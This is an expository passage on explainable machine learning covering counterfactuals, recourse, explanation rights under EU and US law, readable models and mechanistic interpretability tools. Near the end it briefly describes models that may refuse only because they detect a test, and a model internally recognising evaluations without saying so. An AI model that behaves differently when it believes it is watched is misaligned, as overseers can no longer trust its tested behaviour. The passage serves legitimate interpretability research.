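MAD is the median absolute deviation, or how far a typical person is from the median on feature *k*. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which makes them easier to explain.

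They tried this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The search looked for changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. With plain squared distances, and race limited to its two recorded values, it produced impossible grade averages, such as 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With the formula above, it left the grade averages unchanged and altered the exam scores. It also changed the race of both Black students in the sample. To get an average predicted grade, one of them, who had scored 28, would have needed to score 33.5 and be white.

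That answer shows that the model treats Black students worse. The answers for the three white students did not mention race, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual can show that a decision depended on race but cannot show that it didn't. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

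### Recourse: changes a person can make

Nobody can act on advice to be white. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restricted the search to changes a person can make. They define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model, and look for the action *a* that solves

$$\min_{a}\ \mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

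The output +1 stands for approval, and *A*(*x*) is the set of actions available to a person with data *x*. The set excludes changes to fixed features, such as age, and changes in an impossible direction, such as giving up a doctorate. The cost can reflect how much each change would shift the person's percentile rank in the population.

An invented lender shows the difference. It gives one point for every £1,000 of income, takes away two for every £1,000 of debt, adds five for every year in the current job, and lends to anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns £40,000, owes £5,000 and has two years in the job gets 40 − 10 + 10 = 40 points. Suppose the median absolute deviations are £10,000 for income, £4,000 for debt and three years for time in the job. Each of these changes would bring the applicant to exactly 50 points:

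| Change | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two more years in the job | 40 − 10 + 20 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| £10,000 more income | 50 − 10 + 10 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| £6,000 more income and £2,000 less debt | 46 − 6 + 10 | 6/10 + 2/4 = 1.10 |
| £5,000 less debt | 40 − 0 + 10 | 5/4 = 1.25 |

The nearest counterfactual is two more years in the job, which doesn't help someone who needs the loan this year. If the applicant could earn at most £6,000 more in the next few months but could pay off any amount of debt, only the last two rows would be possible. The nearer of those is to earn £6,000 more and repay £2,000.

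Some people have no recourse. An applicant with the same income and debt who has just started a job gets 30 points. Earning £6,000 more and clearing the debt would add 16, leaving the applicant four points short. For linear models like this one, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, the method of Ustun and colleagues can prove that no permitted action would change the decision. The method took under a tenth of a second per person in their experiments. The search that Wachter and colleagues use cannot prove this, because when it finds nothing, it may have missed an action that works.

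### Whether the advice holds up

The table gives four answers for one applicant, and other combinations of income and debt would work too. Wachter and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals exist and recommend giving people a varied set, chosen with their circumstances in mind. Ustun and colleagues propose a "flipset", a list of alternatives that a lender could attach to a refusal. In one of their examples, the applicant could cut five credit cards to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. Such a list is more useful to someone who wants to act than to someone who wants to know why the lender refused. Ustun and colleagues concede that the actions on their lists do not reflect the main reasons for a decision. A lender that selects which alternatives to show can also steer attention away from an embarrassing one.

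Another objection is that changing one feature often changes others. If our applicant can earn £6,000 more only by moving to a new employer, the time in the job drops to zero. The applicant has then followed the advice but has 46 − 6 + 0 = 40 points, the same as at the start. Wachter and colleagues admit that they treat features as independent. They reply that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that independence is a sensible assumption for people checking their records for mistakes. It is sensible for that purpose, because a mistyped debt figure has no effect on anyone's income, but this doesn't justify using counterfactuals as advice. Ustun and colleagues let users add rules about which changes can go together, though someone has to know about the connection first.

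The lender may also replace the model before the person acts. If it raises the pass mark to 55 while the applicant is paying off the debt, the applicant will be refused again with 50 points. Neither paper solves this problem, since Ustun and colleagues define recourse for a fixed model and Wachter and colleagues base their advice on the current one. No search method can guarantee that the advice will stay valid, but a lender could make a commercial commitment to honour the list for, say, six months, even if the model changes.

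### The person changes and the model stays

Even when all these problems are solved, recourse requires the person to change while the model stays the same. This is reasonable if the model is right. An applicant with too much debt may well be better off repaying some of it before borrowing more.

But suppose the points for time in the job come from a quirk in the lender's training data, and people in new jobs repay just as reliably as others. The search still produces the advice to earn £6,000 more and repay £2,000. That advice is accurate, and an applicant who follows it gets the loan. But nobody has corrected the model, in the sense used for the COVID-19 classifiers, so it will still give the next applicant in a new job too few points.

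Listing only the changes a person can make can even hide a fault in the model. In the law-school example, the bias was visible because the explanation listed being white as a change that would alter the Black student's prediction. A recourse method would treat race as fixed and list a still higher exam score instead, which looks like ordinary advice to study harder. Anyone who wants to contest a decision should therefore see the impossible changes too.

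Recourse can still help correct a model if developers use it to audit the model before release. Ustun and colleagues designed their method partly to estimate how many people in a population could reverse a refusal and how difficult that would be. An audit might lead a lender to drop a feature or lower a threshold, but it would not establish that the model is right. A linear model offers everyone recourse if it uses only features people can change and does not give everyone the same answer, even if its weights are absurd. Conversely, Ustun and colleagues construct a case in which the most accurate possible model denies some people recourse because it uses a feature they cannot change.

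### Where the law requires an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data protection law, gives people access to the data that organisations hold about them. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing and with legal or similarly significant effects. The word "explanation" appears only in the law's non-binding preamble, and Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation.

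The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people like her a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of a different procedure would not be enough.

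The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed, although the Court did not make counterfactuals compulsory. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

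Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right. It covers decisions that organisations base on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the wording does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover decisions by a loan officer who relies on a score.

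As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can use this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, reads that date as applying to every remaining provision the EU has not postponed. The EU did not postpone Article 86, but its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, and Article 86 depends on that classification. Even after that date, the Act will cover a private lender's older system only if the system's design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

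American lenders have a more specific duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons or notice of the right to request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, requires lenders to name the factors they actually scored, even when a factor's connection with creditworthiness is obscure, as with the age of a car. But lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They may list "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short or how long would have been enough.

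These reasons resemble feature attributions more than counterfactuals, and like attributions they depend on the choice of baseline. The commentary lets a lender report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, using the average for either applicants who just passed or all applicants. Our applicant got 40 points for income, −10 for debt and 10 for time in the job. If the averages are 42, −4 and 12 for applicants who just passed and 50, −8 and 12 for all applicants, the main reason is debt by the first comparison and income by the second.

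According to ABA Banking Journal (2022), the CFPB warned lenders in a 2022 circular on complex algorithms that they could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their technology was too opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In the notice of withdrawal, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it did not dispute the content of any of the 67 documents covered. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation, which contains no exception for opaque models.

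### Where the law allows review or correction

The GDPR goes furthest towards letting people challenge a decision. When an organisation makes a fully automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision. When another law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. These rights can also apply to credit-scoring firms that do not make the final decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* describes an earlier judgment that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

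The Court treated explanation as a means of exercising these rights, because people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It also linked the right of access to the Article 16 right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. If our applicant's £5,000 debt is a clerical error, correcting it raises the score to 50 and the applicant doesn't have to repay anything. But correcting someone's data does not change the model. A successful challenge under Article 22 changes one decision, and neither article entitles the person to have the lender remove a faulty rule. Enforcement can also be slow. The Court ruled more than five years after an Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet owed its customer an explanation, and it left the Austrian courts to settle her case.

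Article 86 of the AI Act grants a right to an explanation but not to review or correction. Regulation B's rules on refusal notices don't provide for review either. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires investigation of disputed information in credit reports, which can correct the data but not the model. Americans have also been able to challenge the model itself under the doctrine of disparate impact, which makes a lender liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even without any intent to discriminate. According to the National Consumer Law Center's analysis *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a 2026 rule removed this standard from Regulation B after nearly fifty years.

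## Building models that people can read and edit

When someone successfully contests a lender's decision, the lender's model stays the same. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should start with models whose decision rules people can read directly, so that nobody has to explain them afterwards.

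### The case against a second model

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it and discard the black box. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the people who rely on it don't know which decisions it gets wrong.

An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different information. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data. If COMPAS uses age and record in a more complicated way than the formula allows, adding race to the formula can improve the match even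 if COMPAS doesn't use race.

This argument works well against imitations of a whole model, such as TREPAN's decision trees, but it doesn't show that every partial account is false. DeGrave and colleagues found that swapping the letters on two X-rays changed a network's diagnosis. That finding is true of the network, even though it could never replace the network. Rudin also objects that engineers who explain a black box have two models to troubleshoot instead of one, and that judges must combine a score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error.

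### Rule lists, points tables and prototypes

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a short rule list that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, it made false alarms and missed arrests at about the same rates as COMPAS.

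An algorithm called CORELS learned the list from data. It looks for the model *f* that solves

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[f(x_i)\neq y_i\bigr]+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the *n* training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is its number of rules. If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older methods pick one condition at a time without reconsidering the whole model, and may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without checking them. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

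Scoring systems are points tables like those doctors already use. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10, and penalises each extra line in the table. One of its tables predicts arrest within three years of release from five facts, each adding or subtracting one point. For example, being 18 to 24 adds a point and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

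Neither form suits photographs, because a rule about single pixels would be meaningless. Rudin's group instead built prototype networks, which learn small patches of training images as typical examples of each class. To classify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with these patches, so it might match the head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then scores each species by adding up its weighted similarities. The matches are part of the calculation, unlike a heat map drawn afterwards. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person who sees two matching patches still has to guess whether it matched them by colour, shape or texture.

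### The asthma rule

Generalised additive models can capture more complicated patterns than a points table while keeping each feature's effect visible. The version with pairs of features has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

For a model of deaths, *y* is 1 if the patient died, and *g* turns the probability of death into log odds. *β*₀ is the baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve learned from data that gives the points for one feature. A reader can see from the age curve where the risk begins to climb. The last sum covers selected pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and people can view each pair as a coloured grid.

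*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used such a model to revisit a project from the mid-1990s. The project had tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

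The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia, according to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

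The rule was therefore accurate about past patients but dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home as low-risk would have denied them the treatment that made their risk low.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. The team knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could fix such errors by changing a single weight.

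Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients. It had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can set this term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose a patient's terms add up to log odds of −2.0, a risk of 11.9%, and the asthma term contributes −0.4 (an invented figure). Deleting the term raises the predicted risk to 16.8%, and changing it to +0.4 raises the predicted risk to 23.1%.

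In this model, the graph that shows how asthma affects the prediction is also what the model uses to compute it, so people can correct the model by editing the graph. MYCIN's rules worked this way too, but experts had written them by hand. Reading the other graphs revealed faults that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

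### Where an edit can go wrong

Recognizing the asthma term as a fault required doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma, because reading the term alone did not show this. Whether the term is a fault also depends on the model's purpose. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict what happens under existing care, but says the model needs repair before it guides treatment.

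Testing the edit is harder than making it. The asthmatic patients in the test set received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so a model corrected to treat asthma as a risk factor may score worse on them. A better test would need data from asthmatic patients who received ordinary care, which Caruana considers unethical to collect. Caruana and colleagues explain how to edit the model but report no results for an edited version, so the correction rests on medical judgement.

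Correlated features also make a model harder to correct. Suppose the records also listed inhaler prescriptions, and almost every asthmatic patient had one. A model that gives −0.4 to asthma and nothing to inhalers would make nearly the same predictions as one that gives −0.2 to each. Deleting the asthma term from the second model removes only half the fault, and the inhaler term looks too small to worry about. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because the inhaler term could take over the whole −0.4. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining will change the graphs of the features that remain. An editor therefore has to look for every term that could carry the same information.

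### Concept bottlenecks

Additive models need features that are meaningful on their own, and individual pixels aren't. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits an image network into two stages. The first predicts concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. The second computes the answer from those concepts alone. Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

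Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the stages. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts and *g* learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, *f* learns from *g*'s predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$\sum_i\Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\bigl(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

*L*_Y penalises wrong answers, *L*_C penalises wrong concepts, and *λ* sets the weight of the second penalty. The X-ray networks used ten concepts to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird networks used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 species.

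| Network | Knee X-rays: root-mean-square error in grade | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, but it made bird identification less accurate. It helped when the researchers gave each species its own kind of background in training and then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of these birds, and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as a red wing, so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background was less useful as a shortcut for predicting it.

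Koh and colleagues then corrected individual concepts. If a network had mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, they replaced the predicted value with the true one and let *f* recompute the grade. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes these edits to domain experts, but the corrections came from labels already in the dataset, mostly from a single radiologist per image. A radiologist correcting concepts in practice would sometimes be wrong, and Koh and colleagues call for careful studies with people.

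Each of these edits also corrects only one patient's grade and doesn't change the weights, so the network can make the same mistake with the next smudge. The asthma edit, by contrast, changed the prediction for every later patient with asthma. To get the same effect in a concept bottleneck, engineers would have to change how *f* uses a concept or retrain *g* to recognise it better. Because *g* is an opaque network, people can read the model only from the concepts onwards.

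Even the concepts can mislead because of concept leakage, in which training leads a concept's predicted score to carry information besides the concept it is named after. A "bone spur" score, for example, might also encode the patient's age if that helps predict the grade. An editor who replaces the score with the true value for bone spurs also removes the information about age, and the second stage receives an input unlike those it was trained on.

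Koh and colleagues found that edits failed when training put too little weight on the concepts. With the weight *λ* at 0.01, replacing the X-ray network's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), a follow-up on the same two tasks, also notes that results depend heavily on *λ*. On the bird task, the joint network in the table was the most accurate bottleneck and the only one that edits did not improve. A variant that passed probabilities to the second stage responded better to edits, but misidentified 22.4% of birds instead of 19.9%.

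### Whether readable models are less accurate

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart showing that more accurate kinds of model were harder to explain. Rudin points out that the chart had no data behind it, and calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability. Rudin argues that a limited dataset rarely singles out one best model. Many models with different inner workings will be about equally accurate, and together they form what Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

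The argument shows that such a model probably exists, but not that anyone can find it. It is most convincing for tables of meaningful features, where very different algorithms often perform about equally well. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs scored 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests, two methods that combine many decision trees. Neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so they were roughly level with the additive model. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes in a 2018 credit-scoring competition where entrants were asked to build a black box and explain it.

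Readability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model notice errors in its data. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more.

Even a model made of readable tables can be too large to check in full. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. Their additive model matched boosted trees, at 0.783 against 0.784, but it had over 4,000 terms. A doctor can read the few terms that matter most for one patient, but nobody is likely to check all of them for another misleading rule like the one about asthma.

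For images, the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they came from, while Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models lost accuracy on birds and gained it on X-rays. A concept bottleneck needs a good list of concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the bottleneck may discard useful information that the list doesn't cover. Engineers can let this information bypass the concepts, but then editing a concept no longer controls all the information the model has about it.

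Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible but write that language models have no known readable form. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), finds that models built for transparency typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

Rudin proposes two policies that allow for cases where no readable model is as accurate as a black box. The first would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The second, which is weaker, would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. They would then at least have to try building a readable model, which takes time, expertise and sometimes heavy computation.

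### Attempts to build a readable language model

Until recently, researchers had tried readable designs mainly on small language models. Some of these designs restrict the connections inside the network. Another, PRISM, builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has a concept bottleneck between the body of the network and the last layer. The last layer scores every possible next token.

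The company's software first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with some 33,000 named concepts. The model also learned about three times as many concepts without names. For each token *y*, its score is

$$s_y=w_y\cdot\hat k+w_y\cdot\hat u+w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

Here *k̂* is the contribution of the named concepts, *û* is the contribution of the unnamed ones, *ε* is whatever the concepts don't capture, and *w*_y holds the last layer's weights for the token. The parts of the score from *k̂*, *û* and *ε* add up to it exactly, so a user can see how much each concept raised or lowered it. The sum doesn't show how the network identifies concepts, which happens in the opaque layers below.

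In the base model, before training on instructions, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the scores by the company's measure. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it overstates how much a person can read. The names are also imperfect. A language model compared each concept's name with the words the concept promotes most and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. Removing *ε* would have forced everything through the concepts, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because removing it weakened the model too much.

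On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%, about a tenth below the average of six open models of similar size. Those models used two to sixteen times as much computation in training, so the gap doesn't measure how much readability reduces performance. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below five comparable models. Several of the models in both comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and today's leading models are far stronger.

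A better way to measure how much the bottleneck reduces performance is to train similar models with and without it. Madsen and colleagues did this over a thousandfold range of computation and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. This result is encouraging, but it is less secure than it sounds because the concept list took up most of the weights in the smallest models and held back their performance. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

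Naming concepts inside the model did not at first make it controllable. Madsen and colleagues tried steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs, by adding a concept's direction to them. After the main training run, steering had no effect on about a third of the concepts, however strongly it was applied, and it made the writing worse. Training had not included such edits. They then trained the model to respond to added concepts, and its average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, with a writing quality score of 1.06. Naming the concept in a prompt had given the earlier version a concept score of 0.91 and a quality score of 1.59. Making a model write about a chosen subject is also easier than correcting its mistakes. Researchers have tried such correction with a concept bottleneck language model in clinical triage.

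## Reading the internal workings of neural networks

Guide Labs built a layer of named concepts into Steerling-8B before training it. Most language models have no such layer, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability study them as they are. These researchers consider an explanation faithful only if it describes the network's own computation.

Their main argument, which Rudin also made about COMPAS, is that different computations can lead to the same output. One model may refuse to help with a fraud because its training made it honest, and another because it detects that the request is a test. If both refuse in every test, a method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them, and the difference may appear only with real users.

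Inside a language model, each token of text has a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from these lists and adds them to the lists. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's. Each neuron computes one number from a single token's list, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number and adds the result back to the list. Researchers call the list an activation vector and any fixed pattern that one could add to it a direction.

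### Probes: is the information there?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test what information they carry. The usual kind is linear:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here *h* is the activation vector, *w* holds one learned weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose researchers suspect that a chest X-ray network encodes the patient's sex. They run several thousand labelled films through DenseNet-121, save the 1,024 numbers it computes for each, and train a probe to predict sex from them. If the probe is correct on 95% of new films, the numbers contain that information. But this doesn't show that the network uses the information in its diagnosis, because the weights in the network's last layer may cancel it out.

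Researchers keep probes simple because a large one could work out the patient's sex by itself from raw details in the activations. Its success would then reveal little about the network. But when a linear probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up. Probes also need labels, so they can detect only the properties researchers chose to look for.

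### Sparse autoencoders: features without labels

Anthropic (2023) judged individual neurons a poor unit to examine when looking for something unexpected in a network, because many are polysemantic, which means they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The standard explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps only slightly with the others. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that concept's coordinates, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. If only the first concept is present, the check gives 1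 for it and 0 for the others. If the first two are present together, the neurons' values are (0.5, 0.87), and each of those concepts scores only 0.5. This works well as long as concepts rarely occur together, but neither neuron corresponds to a single concept, because the first takes part in all three and the second in two.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features:

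$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

The list *f* gives the strength of each feature and is usually much longer than *h*. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. Each column of *W*_d is one dictionary item, a direction in the space of activations, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. Alone, it would allow thousands of features to be active at once, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers. The second term penalizes the total strength of the features, which favors reconstructions that use few of them. *λ* sets the trade-off between accuracy and fewer active features. Designers also fix the length of each column of *W*_d, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking *f* and enlarging the columns to compensate.

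Neither term refers to meaning. Researchers name a feature after finding it, either by reading the texts that activate it most strongly or by having a language model read them, and the name can be wrong.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that the reconstruction error is significant and shows no sign of going away, so the autoencoders leave out part of what the network computes. The team had predicted that probes built on sparse features would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same work, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good for generating hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but perform worse than simpler tools when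 researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

A newer tool describes activations in ordinary language instead of using the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output. Training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings by independent methods.

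### Activation patching: does the network use it?

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by replacing that activation and measuring how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". Researchers run the Dallas prompt and save its activations. They then run the Oakland prompt, but at one layer and token they replace the activation vector with the saved one. If "Austin" becomes a more likely answer, the saved vector carries information the model uses to choose the capital.

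They can measure the shift by subtracting the model's score for "Sacramento" from its score for "Austin". If *m* is this difference, the effect of the patch is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{Oakland}}}{m_{\text{Dallas}}-m_{\text{Oakland}}}$$

If *m* is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt, a patch that raises the Oakland value to 2 has carried over 6/8, or 75%, of the difference. A probe might identify the state equally well at twenty places in the network even if patching changes the answer at only three of them.

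A patch with no effect is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues list self-repair among the obstacles to understanding networks. When researchers disturb one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so a part that normally matters may seem unimportant. A patch that does have an effect shows what matters for those two prompts, but researchers need to test many more prompts to learn how general the finding is.

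### Circuits and one traced example

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that carry out a task. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by keeping its parts as they are and replacing the activity of everything else with an average. If the model still does the task, the circuit is sufficient for it.

Early circuits were hard to read even when they passed such tests. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes a 2022 circuit that needed over two dozen attention heads to explain a simple behaviour and did not attempt to explain the neurons. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, but in new models that it trained to be easier to interpret. These models are close to the readable designs that Rudin prefers, and Gao only guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

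Anthropic (2025) studied existing models in two steps, first identifying features and then describing how they interact. Its researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of sparse features that predict the neurons' output. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, plus extra nodes for whatever the substitute missed, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another.

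In one example, the researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the question about Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these two groups activated features that favour the word "Austin". The model thus identified the state as an intermediate step, although it never wrote "Texas". The graph also had a weaker direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly relied on simple association.

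Since the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and put in California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento", which is good evidence for the middle step. However, they kept the attention patterns fixed when drawing the graph, so it cannot show what produced those patterns. They also reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions of the method from five organisations.

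### From reading to writing

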